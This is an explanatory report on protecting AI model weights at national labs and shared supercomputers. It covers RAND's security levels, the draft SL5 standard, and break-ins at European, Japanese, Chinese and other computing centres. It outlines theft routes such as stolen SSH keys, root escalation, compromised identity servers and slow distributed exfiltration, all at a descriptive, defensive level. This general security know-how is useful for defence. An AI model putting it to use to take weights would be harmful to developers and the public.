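# Model Weight Security at National AI Labs and the Growing Number of Theft Targets

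## Model weights, how protection is graded, and who builds national models

Model weight security is the protection of trained AI models against copying. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through it and adjusts the weights over weeks or months to improve its predictions. The developer then stores the weights in files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model.

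For some years only a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, held weights that a foreign state might want. Governments have since begun funding national models to serve national languages, support research, or keep public services from depending on foreign suppliers. Universities, research institutes, national laboratories and startups build these models, and much of the work runs on supercomputers shared by many unrelated research groups. Each of these developers is another potential target for thieves seeking weights, or the data and methods behind them.

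The case for guarding weights separately from the rest of a developer's network comes largely from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by a US research organisation. Rebuilding a model takes the training data, technical know-how and a great deal of computing power. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights needs only the architecture, which is the network design the weights fit into, and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An engineer can memorise the architecture, and a thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

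A thief also escapes the developer's control over use. A company that offers its model online can watch for abuse and close accounts, but it cannot do this for a copy on somebody else's machine. The model's own refusals do not help much either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many safeguards are in the weights themselves, so whoever obtains the weights could remove the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version.

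### File size and transfer time

The size of a model's weight file is the number of weights (also called parameters) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a model with 70 billion parameters fills 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Sending it over a 1-gigabit-per-second line takes about 19 minutes. A model with a trillion parameters fills 2 terabytes and takes about 4.5 hours on the same line. Large computing centres often have much faster connections. At 100 gigabits per second, sending the 2 terabytes would take under three minutes if the thief could use the line's full capacity. Compression can shrink the file, as the title of *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) indicates.

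By the same calculation, if a developer capped all traffic leaving the weight store at 1 megabit per second, copying out the trillion-parameter model would take about six months, long enough for someone to notice. The 70-billion-parameter model would take thirteen days. RAND's researchers assumed that frontier models, those at or near the best capability of their time, run to terabytes and that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to spot. Many national models are a good deal smaller, so their size gives them less protection.

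Developers usually have more than one set of weights to guard. Training runs on thousands of chips often fail, so developers regularly save checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights at that point in training. Late checkpoints can be nearly as good as the finished model, and they may stay on shared storage for months before anyone decides what to release.

### Theft, leak, release and distillation

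Weights can reach outsiders through theft, a leak or deliberate release, and both blame and remedy depend on which occurred. In a theft, someone copies the files without permission, either by breaking into the network or by abusing insider access. In a leak, a person or partner who received the files legitimately lets them reach people outside the agreed group, as happened with Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model. In a deliberate release, the developer publishes the files for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. None of the three can be reversed once copies have spread.

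Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weight files. The imitator sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them. The new model has different weights, and securing the original's stored weights does not prevent distillation. RAND counted distillation among its methods of attack because its study covered mimicry of weights as well as copying. Statements about "stolen models" can refer to distillation or to copied weight files, so it helps to check which is meant.

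### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, from frontier AI companies, national security agencies and the security industry, and compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights. They sorted them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, usually through a software flaw
- misusing existing passwords and other credentials
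- undermining the access control system itself
- going around the main defences, for example by finding a less protected copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with machine-learning software
- reaching data or networks by unusual routes, including wiretaps and stray electronic signals
- physical access to the machines
- attacks through suppliers
- recruiting, bribing or blackmailing people

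Most of these attack methods are familiar from other fields, and the researchers found real cases for the large majority. They then asked the experts how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker, called operational capacity categories OC1 to OC5. The experts judged eight of the 38 methods likely infeasible for the three weaker classes and feasible for one or both of the stronger ones. A developer who has faced only criminals may never have had reason to think about those eight.

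A system at a given security level, from SL1 to SL5, should be able to withstand the attacker class with the same number. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Some of the measures RAND added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security products |
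| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts (OC2) | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; guarded data centres; outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups, disgruntled employees (OC3) | Access only through software that resists copying; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies (OC4) | Hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption of weights even while in use; four layers |
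| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network; strict limits on hardware and software suppliers; eight layers |

The definition of SL5, the highest level, is worded less confidently than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attackers its level covers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024, RAND's researchers judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

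For a university or public institute, the step from SL2 to SL3 probably matters most. SL2 is ordinary good practice carried out thoroughly. RAND's threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders, although the researchers called them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 covers insiders and requires the developer to reduce the number of people with access to the weights. The experts disagreed sharply about how far to go. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. An open research consortium would find it hard to restrict access that much.

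The scale is less precise than its numbering suggests. The feasibility scores roughly mark the middle of expert opinion, and experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some believed the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also did not say which models need which level. That depends on what a model can do, whether its abilities threaten national security, and whether a comparable model is available elsewhere. A developer with a modest model could reasonably stop at SL2.

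### The SL5 standard of 2026

RAND described SL5 in outline. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a more detailed specification, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, as a preliminary draft (version 0.1). They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that draws on security staff from AI companies, former government officials and data centre operators. Theதraft is meant to counter an operation comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion, backed by a state's existing infrastructure. It concentrates on measures that take years to arrange.

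The network must be air-gapped, meaning cut off from the internet and from every less protected network. It contains "weight enclaves", still more isolated areas that hold the most sensitive models and run only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. Each enclave must fit within one physical site, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth should prevent the weights from leaving even if every other defence fails. Larger transfers must use encrypted physical media. The drafters concede that these restrictions may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

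The requirements for buildings follow the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, and the only windows are those that safety codes require, which must not open. Shielding keeps radio signals from leaving the room, and special power equipment prevents anyone from inferring activity from the electricity supply. Wireless devices are banned. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that prevent anyone from following another person in.

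Hardware is further from ready. AI chips should keep the weights encrypted except inside the chip, block access from the host computer, encrypt traffic between chips and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in the commercial products. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on a secure area in the host's main processor for some of this protection, and manufacturers of commercial chips assume that no attacker will physically reach them. Because these features take years to develop, a buyer has to press for them while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. A national developer that rents someone else's supercomputer is in a poor position to do that.

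Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, with deeper background checks, closer monitoring and more restrictions as access grows. Vetting for the top two levels includes interviews with the person and their referees. Only staff at the highest level may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Two people must approve any operation on the weights. The draft leaves open whether a private organisation can vet people well enough without government help. A state laboratory with its own clearance system may have an advantage here that a university lacks.

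The mission statement in the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* concerns US AI labs and acknowledges that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5. The draft aims to make SL5 attainable by 2028 or 2029. For most national developers, it is more useful for gauging how far they are from SL5 than as a plan for reaching it.

Guidance better suited to national labs has begun to appear. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft published in July by NIST, the US standards agency, builds on earlier work on supercomputer security and examines where AI data centres differ. That starting point suits institutions that train models on research supercomputers. NIST's agenda for a workshop that month (2026) lists a RAND talk on an SL3 standard. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a survey of existing rules by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation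 (FAI), treats capable states and sophisticated insiders as the threats to plan for and covers sabotage of training runs as well as theft.

### Ten national developers

National developers are organised in very different ways. Some are a single institute with its own computer, some are a consortium spread over many countries, and some are a set of rival companies with public support.

| Project | Who builds it | Machine | Are the weights open? |
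|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Alps | Yes |
| OpenEuroLLM, European Union | About 20 universities, companies and computing centres | Several European public supercomputers | Open release is the stated aim |
| ALIA, Spain | Barcelona Supercomputing Center, with partners | MareNostrum 5 | Yes |
| GPT-NL, Netherlands | The research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and the academic IT cooperative SURF | Snellius | No, access under licence |
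| Sovereign model programme, South Korea | Rival teams under company leadership, at the start including SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage | Company clusters and state-funded chips | Yes, for several models |
| LLM-jp, Japan | National Institute of Informatics, with university and company researchers | Public research machines and rented cloud | Yes |
| Department of Energy laboratories, United States | Argonne (with AuroraGPT) and others | Aurora and other laboratory supercomputers | Varies by project |
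| Falcon, United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Amazon's commercial cloud, for early large versions | Yes, some under the institute's own licence |
| Pengcheng models, China | Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | Pengcheng Cloud Brain, with Huawei chips | In part |
| Sarvam, India | Sarvam AI, a startup with support from the IndiaAI Mission | State-subsidised chips | Yes, for several models |

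Most of these developers release their finished weights publicly or plan to. RAND's researchers noted that guarding copies of a model has no value once the model is public. A thief at such a developer would instead target checkpoints of an unreleased model, versions adapted for a ministry or a company with confidential data, the training data, or an unpublished method. Closed developers need to keep their weights secret permanently, while open developers need to do so only until release, perhaps some months per model.

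The third column shows a different weakness, which is that a developer using a shared supercomputer does not control who else has an account, how quickly the operators fix software flaws, or who can read the storage system with administrator rights. RAND designed its levels for organisations that control these things.

### The public record of weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, states that no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. The leaks of LLaMA and the Mistral model do not contradict this, because nobody had to break in to obtain those weights.

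The closest publicly reported case since then is a pair of break-ins at Fireworks AI, a US company that runs and adapts models for more than 10,000 customers. Fireworks discovered the first on October 6, 2026, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reports that this intrusion involved misuse of internal credentials and, for a limited set of accounts, affected what Fireworks called "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Later that month, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, and on October 24 they used it to reach the development systems and run their own job there (Greig, 2026).

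Whether this was a theft of weights depends on what "incomplete models" means and whether the intruders copied them. In *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, 杨 (2026) lists unfinished model weights of a few customers among the data that the attackers accessed. 杨 also writes that the attackers aimed to steal access tokens and resell computing power, which would make the weights a by-product. Access does not prove copying, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the weights included those of a frontier model or a national developer's model. Still, the episode shows that unfinished weights are accessible to ordinary, profit-seeking criminals, two levels below the state operations that dominate discussion of the subject.

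The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has occurred. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner may never notice. RAND's researchers observed that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. A public institute with a small security team is less likely than a large company to detect such an intruder. For now, the best evidence on how national developers could lose their weights comes from break-ins at similar institutions where the intruders wanted something other than weights.

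## The 2020 break-ins at Europe's academic supercomputers

In May 2020, intruders broke into supercomputers at universities and research centres in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. They logged in with keys stolen from researchers and moved from one centre to another. INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reported that nearly a dozen supercomputers and data centres were affected. Nobody has reported that the intruders took AI models, but some of the same centres now train such models on machines that work in much the same way.

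### How a shared supercomputer works

A supercomputer is made up of many computers, called nodes, joined by a very fast network. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a NIST guide, describes the usual layout. Outside users connect to login nodes, where they prepare their work, and to data transfer nodes, which move files in and out. To run a calculation, a user submits a job to a scheduler, which queues it until enough compute nodes are free. The compute nodes, sometimes tens of thousands of them, read from and write to a shared file store that holds petabytes (thousands of terabytes). Separate management servers run the scheduler and control the software on every node, and only administrators may log in to them.

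Many unrelated research groups keep files in the same store, often separated only by file permissions and the operating systems that enforce them. Guo and colleagues add that on some systems, anyone with administrator (root) rights on one compute node effectively has them on every machine.

Most people who use a supercomputing centre work somewhere else. *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026), by James Davenport, a mathematician and computer scientist who led the response to the break-in at the University of Bath, describes the arrangement in Britain in 2020. About 40 universities had their own machine, about six larger machines served regions, and one, ARCHER in Edinburgh, served the whole country. Researchers started on their local machine and moved up to the larger ones. The heaviest users and their research students kept accounts on as many machines as they could. A centre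 therefore had no control over many of the computers people used to log in to it.

Long jobs also delay security updates. Bath let jobs on its machine, Balena, run for up to a week. Before a major update, the administrators had to wait for running jobs to finish, which could take a week or more. They updated Balena about once a year. In May 2020 it was frozen at an old Linux release, and the company that had assembled it had gone into liquidation.

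Researchers log in to these machines with SSH, a program for secure remote connections. To avoid typing a password each time, many use a pair of keys. The public key goes on each machine they want to reach, and the private key stays on their own computer. Anyone who copies the private key can log in as that researcher, unless a passphrase protects it. SSH allows an empty passphrase, and a centre's administrators see only the public key, so they cannot tell whether the private key is protected. SSH also keeps a list of the machines a user has connected to, and many users store their login settings for other machines next to it. Davenport considers these files very useful to an attacker.

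### The events of May 2020

ARCHER's operators took the service offline on Monday, May 11, citing a "security exploitation", according to the security company Duo. On Wednesday they advised users to change their passwords and SSH keys, and said that intruders had compromised several computers in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. By the end of that week the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich had isolated its machines. The Hawk system in Stuttgart, the Taurus system in Dresden and three services at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre were also unavailable. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* also lists a cluster in Freiburg and several others in Baden-Württemberg. On Saturday, May 16, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) announced that it had detected malicious activity and suspended outside access, according to SecurityWeek's *Crypto-Mining Campaign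 Hits European Supercomputers*.

The sites probably did not announce the break-ins in the order they happened. On May 19, Davenport told a senior colleague that there was strong evidence of the attack in Germany before it reached Britain, probably through ARCHER. Bath treated May 3 to 15 as the period when its machine was under attack, so the intruders may have been active for a week before ARCHER shut down.

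The security team of EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, published details of two incidents that week. Cado Security, a British company that analysed the malware, relayed the findings. In one incident, the intruders logged in from three networks they had already compromised: a university in Kraków, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the China Science and Technology Network. The Chinese addresses are therefore little evidence of who was responsible. EGI's investigators could not confirm how the intruders had first obtained the keys, according to WeLiveSecurity (2020).

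The intruders were able to spread largely because researchers often held accounts at several centres. A key stolen at one centre opened the same person's account at the next, where the login looked like an ordinary visit by a known user. Bath's security manager found one account through which the intruders could have entered. An intruder who then gained administrator rights could read every other user's files, including any private keys left there, and each of those keys might open accounts at further centres. On May 13, another centre warned Bath that its intruder had gained administrator rights, using one tool to take control and another that seemed to be for altering the logs.

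### How the warning reached Bath

Davenport's account is unusual because it records what a small university team knew and when, often to the minute. Bath had no incident plan for its supercomputer, Balena, which had 400 users, half of them students. The manager responsible for it was on paternity leave. At 23:23 on May 11, the manager forwarded the system administrator an email about ARCHER with an uninformative subject line. The team began work about fourteen hours later, on the afternoon of May 12, and asked Davenport to take charge. That evening the administrator saw no sign that anyone had gained full control of Balena, and the team temporarily blocked connections from it to other systems. The next afternoon the administrator concluded that intruders had compromised Balena, and the team took it offline, forty hours after the first warning.

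Jülich had passed the warning to the German branch of Cray, the supercomputer manufacturer. Cray's German staff told their British colleagues, who told ARCHER. Within Britain, the regional centres shared information mainly among themselves, and Bath heard early only because its manager sat on their technical group. Davenport thinks universities without such a connection were much worse off. Even at Bath, the mail system classified the team's messages about the incident as spam. The news reached the director of the university's IT department but went no higher, and the vice-chancellor was angry to have been left out.

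The team then had to decide how much to shut down. Users logged in to Balena with their main university passwords, and the university was days away from its first online examinations. Standard practice would have been to reset the passwords of all 25,000 account holders, but Davenport limited the reset to people who had used Balena during the attack. The team had no evidence that the intruders had captured other passwords, but could not rule it out.

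Bath restored the service on May 22 without finding the flaw that gave the intruders administrator rights. The administrator had been trying to install a newer version of Linux, but nobody could be sure that it fixed the flaw, so the team kept the old version and updated it. Davenport thinks the flaw was probably a zero-day, meaning one that had no fix at the time. If so, more frequent updates would not have kept the intruders out. Six years later, Davenport writes that the "UNCLAS community", people without access to classified information, "still doesn't know what the hack was". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the investigation and may know more. Without a public explanation, other centres cannot check whether they had the same flaw.

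### Mining or camouflage

Most published accounts explain the attacks as theft of computing power. EGI's investigators found programs that mined Monero, a cryptocurrency, and in one case the intruders set them to run only at night to avoid notice. DatacenterDynamics considered that, if EGI's account was correct, the intruders were more likely to be financially motivated criminals than spies. Davenport and others doubted this explanation and suspected the mining was camouflage.

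The evidence is consistent with both cryptocurrency mining and espionage. EGI described two incidents and would not say whether they were connected, so mining at some centres does not establish what the intruders wanted at ARCHER or Bath. On Balena, Davenport's team found preparations for further activity but no evidence of whether data had been taken. The timing is weak evidence for espionage, because many of the machines were running COVID-19 research. On May 13, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that hackers linked to the Chinese government were targeting such research. Nobody has publicly tied those hackers to the supercomputer break-ins.

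An intruder's access matters more to the security of model weights than their motive, because a criminal who has taken over a supercomputer to mine cryptocurrency can also copy the data stored on it or sell the access to someone who will.

### What the same access would reach today

CSCS replaced the machines it ran in 2020 with Alps, on which the Swiss developers trained Apertus. At Jülich, the German consortium OpenGPT-X trained its Teuken language model on JUWELS, one of the systems that went offline in May 2020. Stuttgart's centre now leads HammerHAI, an EU-backed "AI factory" that offers computing power and support to companies and researchers. In Britain, the operators of Isambard, a regional machine, exchanged warnings with Bath in 2020. The team behind Isambard has since built the national AI supercomputer Isambard-AI in Bristol.

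On such a machine, an intruder with administrator rights could normally read everything in the shared file store, including the checkpoints of models in training, the training data, the code and any login keys that users keep there. Guo and colleagues write that administrators' control over storage cannot be effectively separated from their control over the computers that use it. Checkpoints are also easy to find because of their file names and enormous sizes. Centres regularly clear old files from the fastest storage, so users move the checkpoints they want to keep to slower systems that hold them for years, or to archives that hold them for decades, and every copy needs as much protection as the original.

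Model weights are easier to smuggle out of an academic supercomputing centre than out of a company that caps its outgoing traffic. Scientists routinely move terabytes between centres, so a stolen checkpoint could be mistaken for ordinary research data, such as the output of a climate simulation. Many centres also leave conventional firewalls off their data transfer nodes because the firewalls would slow transfers.

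The intruder could also change files. Altered training data or weights might damage a model without anyone noticing. Many centres do not back up users' data by default. Bath's rule in 2020 was that nobody should put sensitive data on the supercomputer. Storing an unreleased national model on such a machine would break that rule unless the centre added protection for it.

### Two-factor login and the limits of checking identity

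The most direct response to stolen keys is to require a second credential. Before reopening ARCHER, its operators announced that every user would need both a password and a new SSH key protected by a passphrase. This stops a thief who has only the key, but not one who controls the researcher's computer and can record everything typed there, so stronger systems require a code from a phone or the touch of a physical security key.

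Centres have adopted multifactor login at different speeds. NERSC, a large US research computing centre, requires it of its users. GWDG's *What 2FA methods are available?*, an undated help page from a computing centre in Göttingen, describes "very limited support", with physical keys working on only a small fraction of login nodes. An intruder can look for the centre with the weakest login and collect any SSH keys its users have left there.

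Two-factor login also protects only the initial entry to a system. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a draft of NIST's more detailed rules, requires it for access but lets users move between machines within the system without a second check, as long as they keep the same identity. Normal security practice is to make users prove their identity again at intervals. On a supercomputer, this can interrupt work that runs for days, and the draft notes that operators often set the interval to "infinity". It also acknowledges that encrypting traffic within the system may not yet be practical, and suggests private networks instead.

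NIST published the final version in May 2026. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapt 60 of NIST's general security controls to supercomputers, partly to protect AI models. The logging priorities in the 2025 draft are awkward for a developer guarding model weights. Detailed logging goes first on the management servers and then on the login nodes. The compute nodes and the file store, which hold the weights, come last because recording everything there would produce enormous volumes of data and slow the machine. The drafters also say that a system shared by several tenants may need its own additional rules.

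### Separating the tenants

Once someone is inside, a model's security depends on how well the centre separates its users from one another. In the 2024 guide, Guo and colleagues recommend separate physical networks to keep ordinary users away from the management servers. They also recommend resetting the graphics chips and restarting the nodes between jobs, so that the next user does not find parts of a model left in memory, and encrypting stored files with a separate key for each user or group, so that even an administrator cannot read them.

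The last of these comes closest to protecting a checkpoint from an intruder with administrator rights. But training software has to decrypt the weights to use them, and someone in full control of the compute node could try to read them at that moment. Protecting the weights during use would require chips like those the draft SL5 standard calls for.

Every security measure also uses computing time. A node cannot run jobs while it restarts, and scanning several petabytes for malware slows everyone's jobs. Guo and colleagues write that users may value security only as long as it does not noticeably slow the machine or hinder their research. Much of the guidance is therefore about keeping the slowdown as small as possible.

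### The design of Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI is the best-documented attempt to build a shared AI supercomputer with the lessons of 2020 in mind. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the larger of its two phases has 27 petabytes of storage. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) presents a "zero-trust" design, in which a connection isn't trusted just because it comes from inside the network. The design follows NIST's division into zones and gives each user only the permissions attached to their role.

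At the University of Bristol, supercomputer users prove who they are through an outside identity provider, such as their own university, with a second factor. Their permissions expire after a set time. The university's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* describes two of the programs used for this, Conch, which issues SSH certificates, and Clifton, which manages users' connections. A certificate makes a user's key valid for a limited period. In 2020 a stolen key worked until somebody removed it, and the intruders could try it at one centre after another. A thief who copied a key but had no current certificate could not use it to log in at Bristol.

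A thief who controls a researcher's laptop could still act during a valid session, and the centre relies on every partner institution to check identities properly. The login system also cannot stop someone from using an unknown flaw to turn an ordinary account into an administrator's, which is apparently what happened in 2020. Such an attack could start from many accounts, because Isambard-AI belongs to a national programme with thousands of users, including start-ups and small companies, and the programme's portal creates accounts within seconds once a project is approved. RAND's advice to limit the number of people with access to weights is hard to apply on a machine built to let in as many people as possible, since any of them could use such a flaw to get the weights.

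The speed of the portal suggests that better login security need not make a supercomputer harder to use. The change is harder for older centres, whose users already have working habits. When Isambard's team suggested disabling all SSH keys in 2020, Davenport expected considerable trouble for researchers. The Flemish centres disabled theirs even though they had found nothing abnormal. VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) announced that every key uploaded before that date would stop working a week later. Stricter login rules are a particular problem for overnight transfers between centres, when nobody is awake to enter a code. International projects are affected most, because their members have to meet several centres' requirements at once.

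### Break-ins since 2024

Weak security can lead to greater losses. *Computer Security*, an article by the security office of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, describes intruders who mined cryptocurrency for months on dozens of servers at one of CERN's partner sites. After the discovery in October 2024, the site went offline, and five administrators spent the next four months responding. CERN estimated the total loss at 30 to 40 months of staff time and a tenth of the site's investment in computing power. The site would still have to pay for the security measures it had lacked.

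In late May 2026, intruders installed mining software on Lengau, South Africa's national research supercomputer. In a reply to parliament, the science minister blamed vulnerabilities in an ageing system (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Cause of breach on SA’s supercomputer revealed*). The manufacturers no longer fully supported some of its parts, and Bath had a similar problem six years earlier. The operators have since strengthened access controls, divided the network more strictly and begun watching for unusual computing jobs.

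The break-in at Fugaku, in Kobe, more closely resembles the 2020 break-ins. Fugaku was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2020 to 2022, and Japanese researchers used it to train Fugaku-LLM, a language model released in 2024. Between November 10 and 13, 2026, intruders attacked a web page that displayed the machine's operating status, according to ServerNews' *Японский суперкомпьютер Fugaku взломали через страницу мониторинга* (2026). Xinhua's *Unauthorized access detected on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer* (2026) reported on November 16 that RIKEN, the state-backed institute that runs Fugaku, had suspended it without giving a date for its return. Two-factor login doesn't help if intruders can get in through a public page that requires no login.

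日本時事新聞's *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026) reports that RIKEN first said the intruders might have taken the names and email addresses of up to 4,222 Fugaku users, and of 375 users of a second machine built for AI research. On November 20 RIKEN added that the intruders had reached Fugaku users' addresses, telephone numbers and identity-check records. The most far-reaching loss was 430 keys for connecting to outside systems. ServerNews' *Из систем суперкомпьютера Fugaku украдены сотни закрытых ключей* (2026) describes them as private keys to other supercomputers and to cloud services. The headline of Udinmwen's *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer* (2026) reports stolen credentials for over 4,500 users, but that number matches the people whose personal details were exposed, and the reported number of keys is far smaller.

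Even 430 keys could open accounts at many other institutions until administrators there revoke them, which they can do only if RIKEN or the users tell them which keys to revoke. No published account mentions stolen model files. Udinmwen reported on November 21 that RIKEN still did not know what had left its network.

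## The alleged theft from China's National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin

In February 2026, an anonymous seller advertised more than 10 petabytes of data, supposedly stolen from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin. The state-owned centre opened in 2009 and was China's first national supercomputing centre. Yee reported for CNN, in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*, that it serves more than 6,000 clients, including science and defence agencies. Fliegerfaust's *Tianjin supercomputer breach*, an article on an aerospace site, cites the centre's own figure of nearly 10,000 institutions and adds that the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, helped to build the centre. Like the European supercomputers that intruders entered in 2020, the Tianjin machine is shared by unrelated organisations, but some of its users design weapons.

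An account called airborneshark1 first posted the offer on a criminal forum on February 4, according to the *February Cybercrime Update* (2026), a monthly review by the security company SpyCloud. Two days later, an account called FlamingChina posted samples on Telegram. SpyCloud's analysts think the same person runs both accounts. FlamingChina linked the data to the military university and to China's two main state aircraft makers. CNN brought the story to a wide audience on April 7.

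The reported prices vary widely. SpyCloud's analysts put the full dataset at 10 Monero, or about $320 by their conversion. Marc Hofer, a researcher who writes the blog NetAskari, saw an offer to show the list of files for $3,000, followed by an auction. CNN's experts spoke of thousands of dollars for a preview and hundreds of thousands for everything. Fliegerfaust treats these differences as a reason for scepticism, but SpyCloud's conversion is probably wrong, which would explain part of the gap. A single Monero coin has cost well over $100 for years, so ten would have cost thousands of dollars.

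### What the samples contain

Hofer reviewed the February samples in March, and NetAskari judged them genuine in *China's massive data leak of military secrets*. The few gigabytes of files included reports, handbooks, radar data and physics simulations, many from 2024 and 2025. One document, a 2025 test report on a bunker-busting weapon, was marked secret for ten years. It contained computer models of possible targets, including an aircraft carrier and a HIMARS rocket launcher, a US system that Taiwan recently acquired. The seller also released screenshots of internal file directories and some users' login details.

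SpyCloud's analysts found a user manual for a system called HPC1, a folder of airflow calculations for aircraft, and another on the stealth design of flying-wing drones. They thought the screenshots pointed to Tianjin rather than another of China's national supercomputing centres. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told CNN that the files were what one would expect from such a centre and reflected its wide range of customers.

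These judgements make wholesale forgery unlikely. A forger would probably not have included the pirated copy of engineering software that SpyCloud found in the drone folder. But the files could be real and still have come from a few of the centre's customers or one employee's computer. The directory screenshots are the best evidence that someone reached the centre itself, but nobody outside the centre can verify them.

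### What nobody has verified

CNN could not confirm where the data came from or anything the seller said about it. The samples make up less than a millionth of the claimed total, so even if every file in them is authentic, they provide little evidence of how much data was taken. Hofer wrote that the hackers might have taken much less and exaggerated to raise the price. Fliegerfaust notes that the seller has published no full list of files and no network records that an outsider could examine.

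The malware archivist vx-underground was more doubtful, according to PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026). vx-underground follows most such incidents and had never come across the name FlamingChina. Hofer also thinks the name is a temporary alias.

Chinese authorities appear to have neither confirmed nor denied the alleged theft. CNN asked the science ministry and the internet regulator for comment, and neither had replied by April 10, when *Alleged 10 Petabyte Data Theft From China’s Tianjin Supercomputing Hub* (Underhill, 2026) still described the breach as unconfirmed. The centre's public notices page had no warning about it on that date. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on April 9, 2026*, the official transcript of a briefing two days after CNN's story, contains no question or answer about Tianjin, and neither does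 the ministry's transcript for April 10. This silence doesn't help establish whether the theft happened, because a government might keep quiet about a real theft of military data and might equally ignore a false claim of one.

### The claimed break-in

Hofer later reached someone on Telegram who claimed to be the hacker. According to NetAskari's *NSCC hack*, this person said they got in through a compromised "VPN domain controller". A VPN gives outside users an encrypted connection to an internal network, and a domain controller is a server that stores accounts and controls who can log in. The centre's website does offer a VPN login.

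If the account is true, the failure was worse than the theft of keys in 2020. A stolen key opens one researcher's account, while someone who controls the server that checks identities can pose as any user it manages. That would explain how one seller had files from so many unrelated projects. A dishonest administrator would also explain it. Hofer at first suspected inside help because he thought somebody would eventually have noticed so much data leaving.

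The supposed hacker told Hofer that the copying took about six months. A botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one person's control, fetched the data piece by piece and stored it. In late March the botnet could allegedly still reach the centre and replace any damaged files. If so, the centre still had not blocked the hacker's access seven weeks after the seller first advertised the data.

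### Testing the volume

Copying ten petabytes in 180 days would have required an average speed of 5.1 gigabits per second around the clock, or about 56 terabytes a day. If the intruders had copied data for only eight hours each night, they would have needed more than 15 gigabits per second.

Either rate is possible for a large computing centre. The lower one would use half of a 10-gigabit connection, or a twentieth of a 100-gigabit one. Cary told CNN that the attacker made an alarm less likely by pulling the data to many servers, because defenders tend to notice one large transfer sooner than many small ones. At the lower rate, each of 1,000 servers would receive about 5 megabits per second, roughly the rate of a streamed film.

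However, dividing the flow does not reduce the total, so an operator who added up all the data leaving the centre would have seen an extra 56 terabytes every day for half a year. Either nobody was monitoring the total, or normal traffic was so heavy and irregular that the increase did not stand out. The second explanation is plausible because large transfers are routine at a supercomputing centre.

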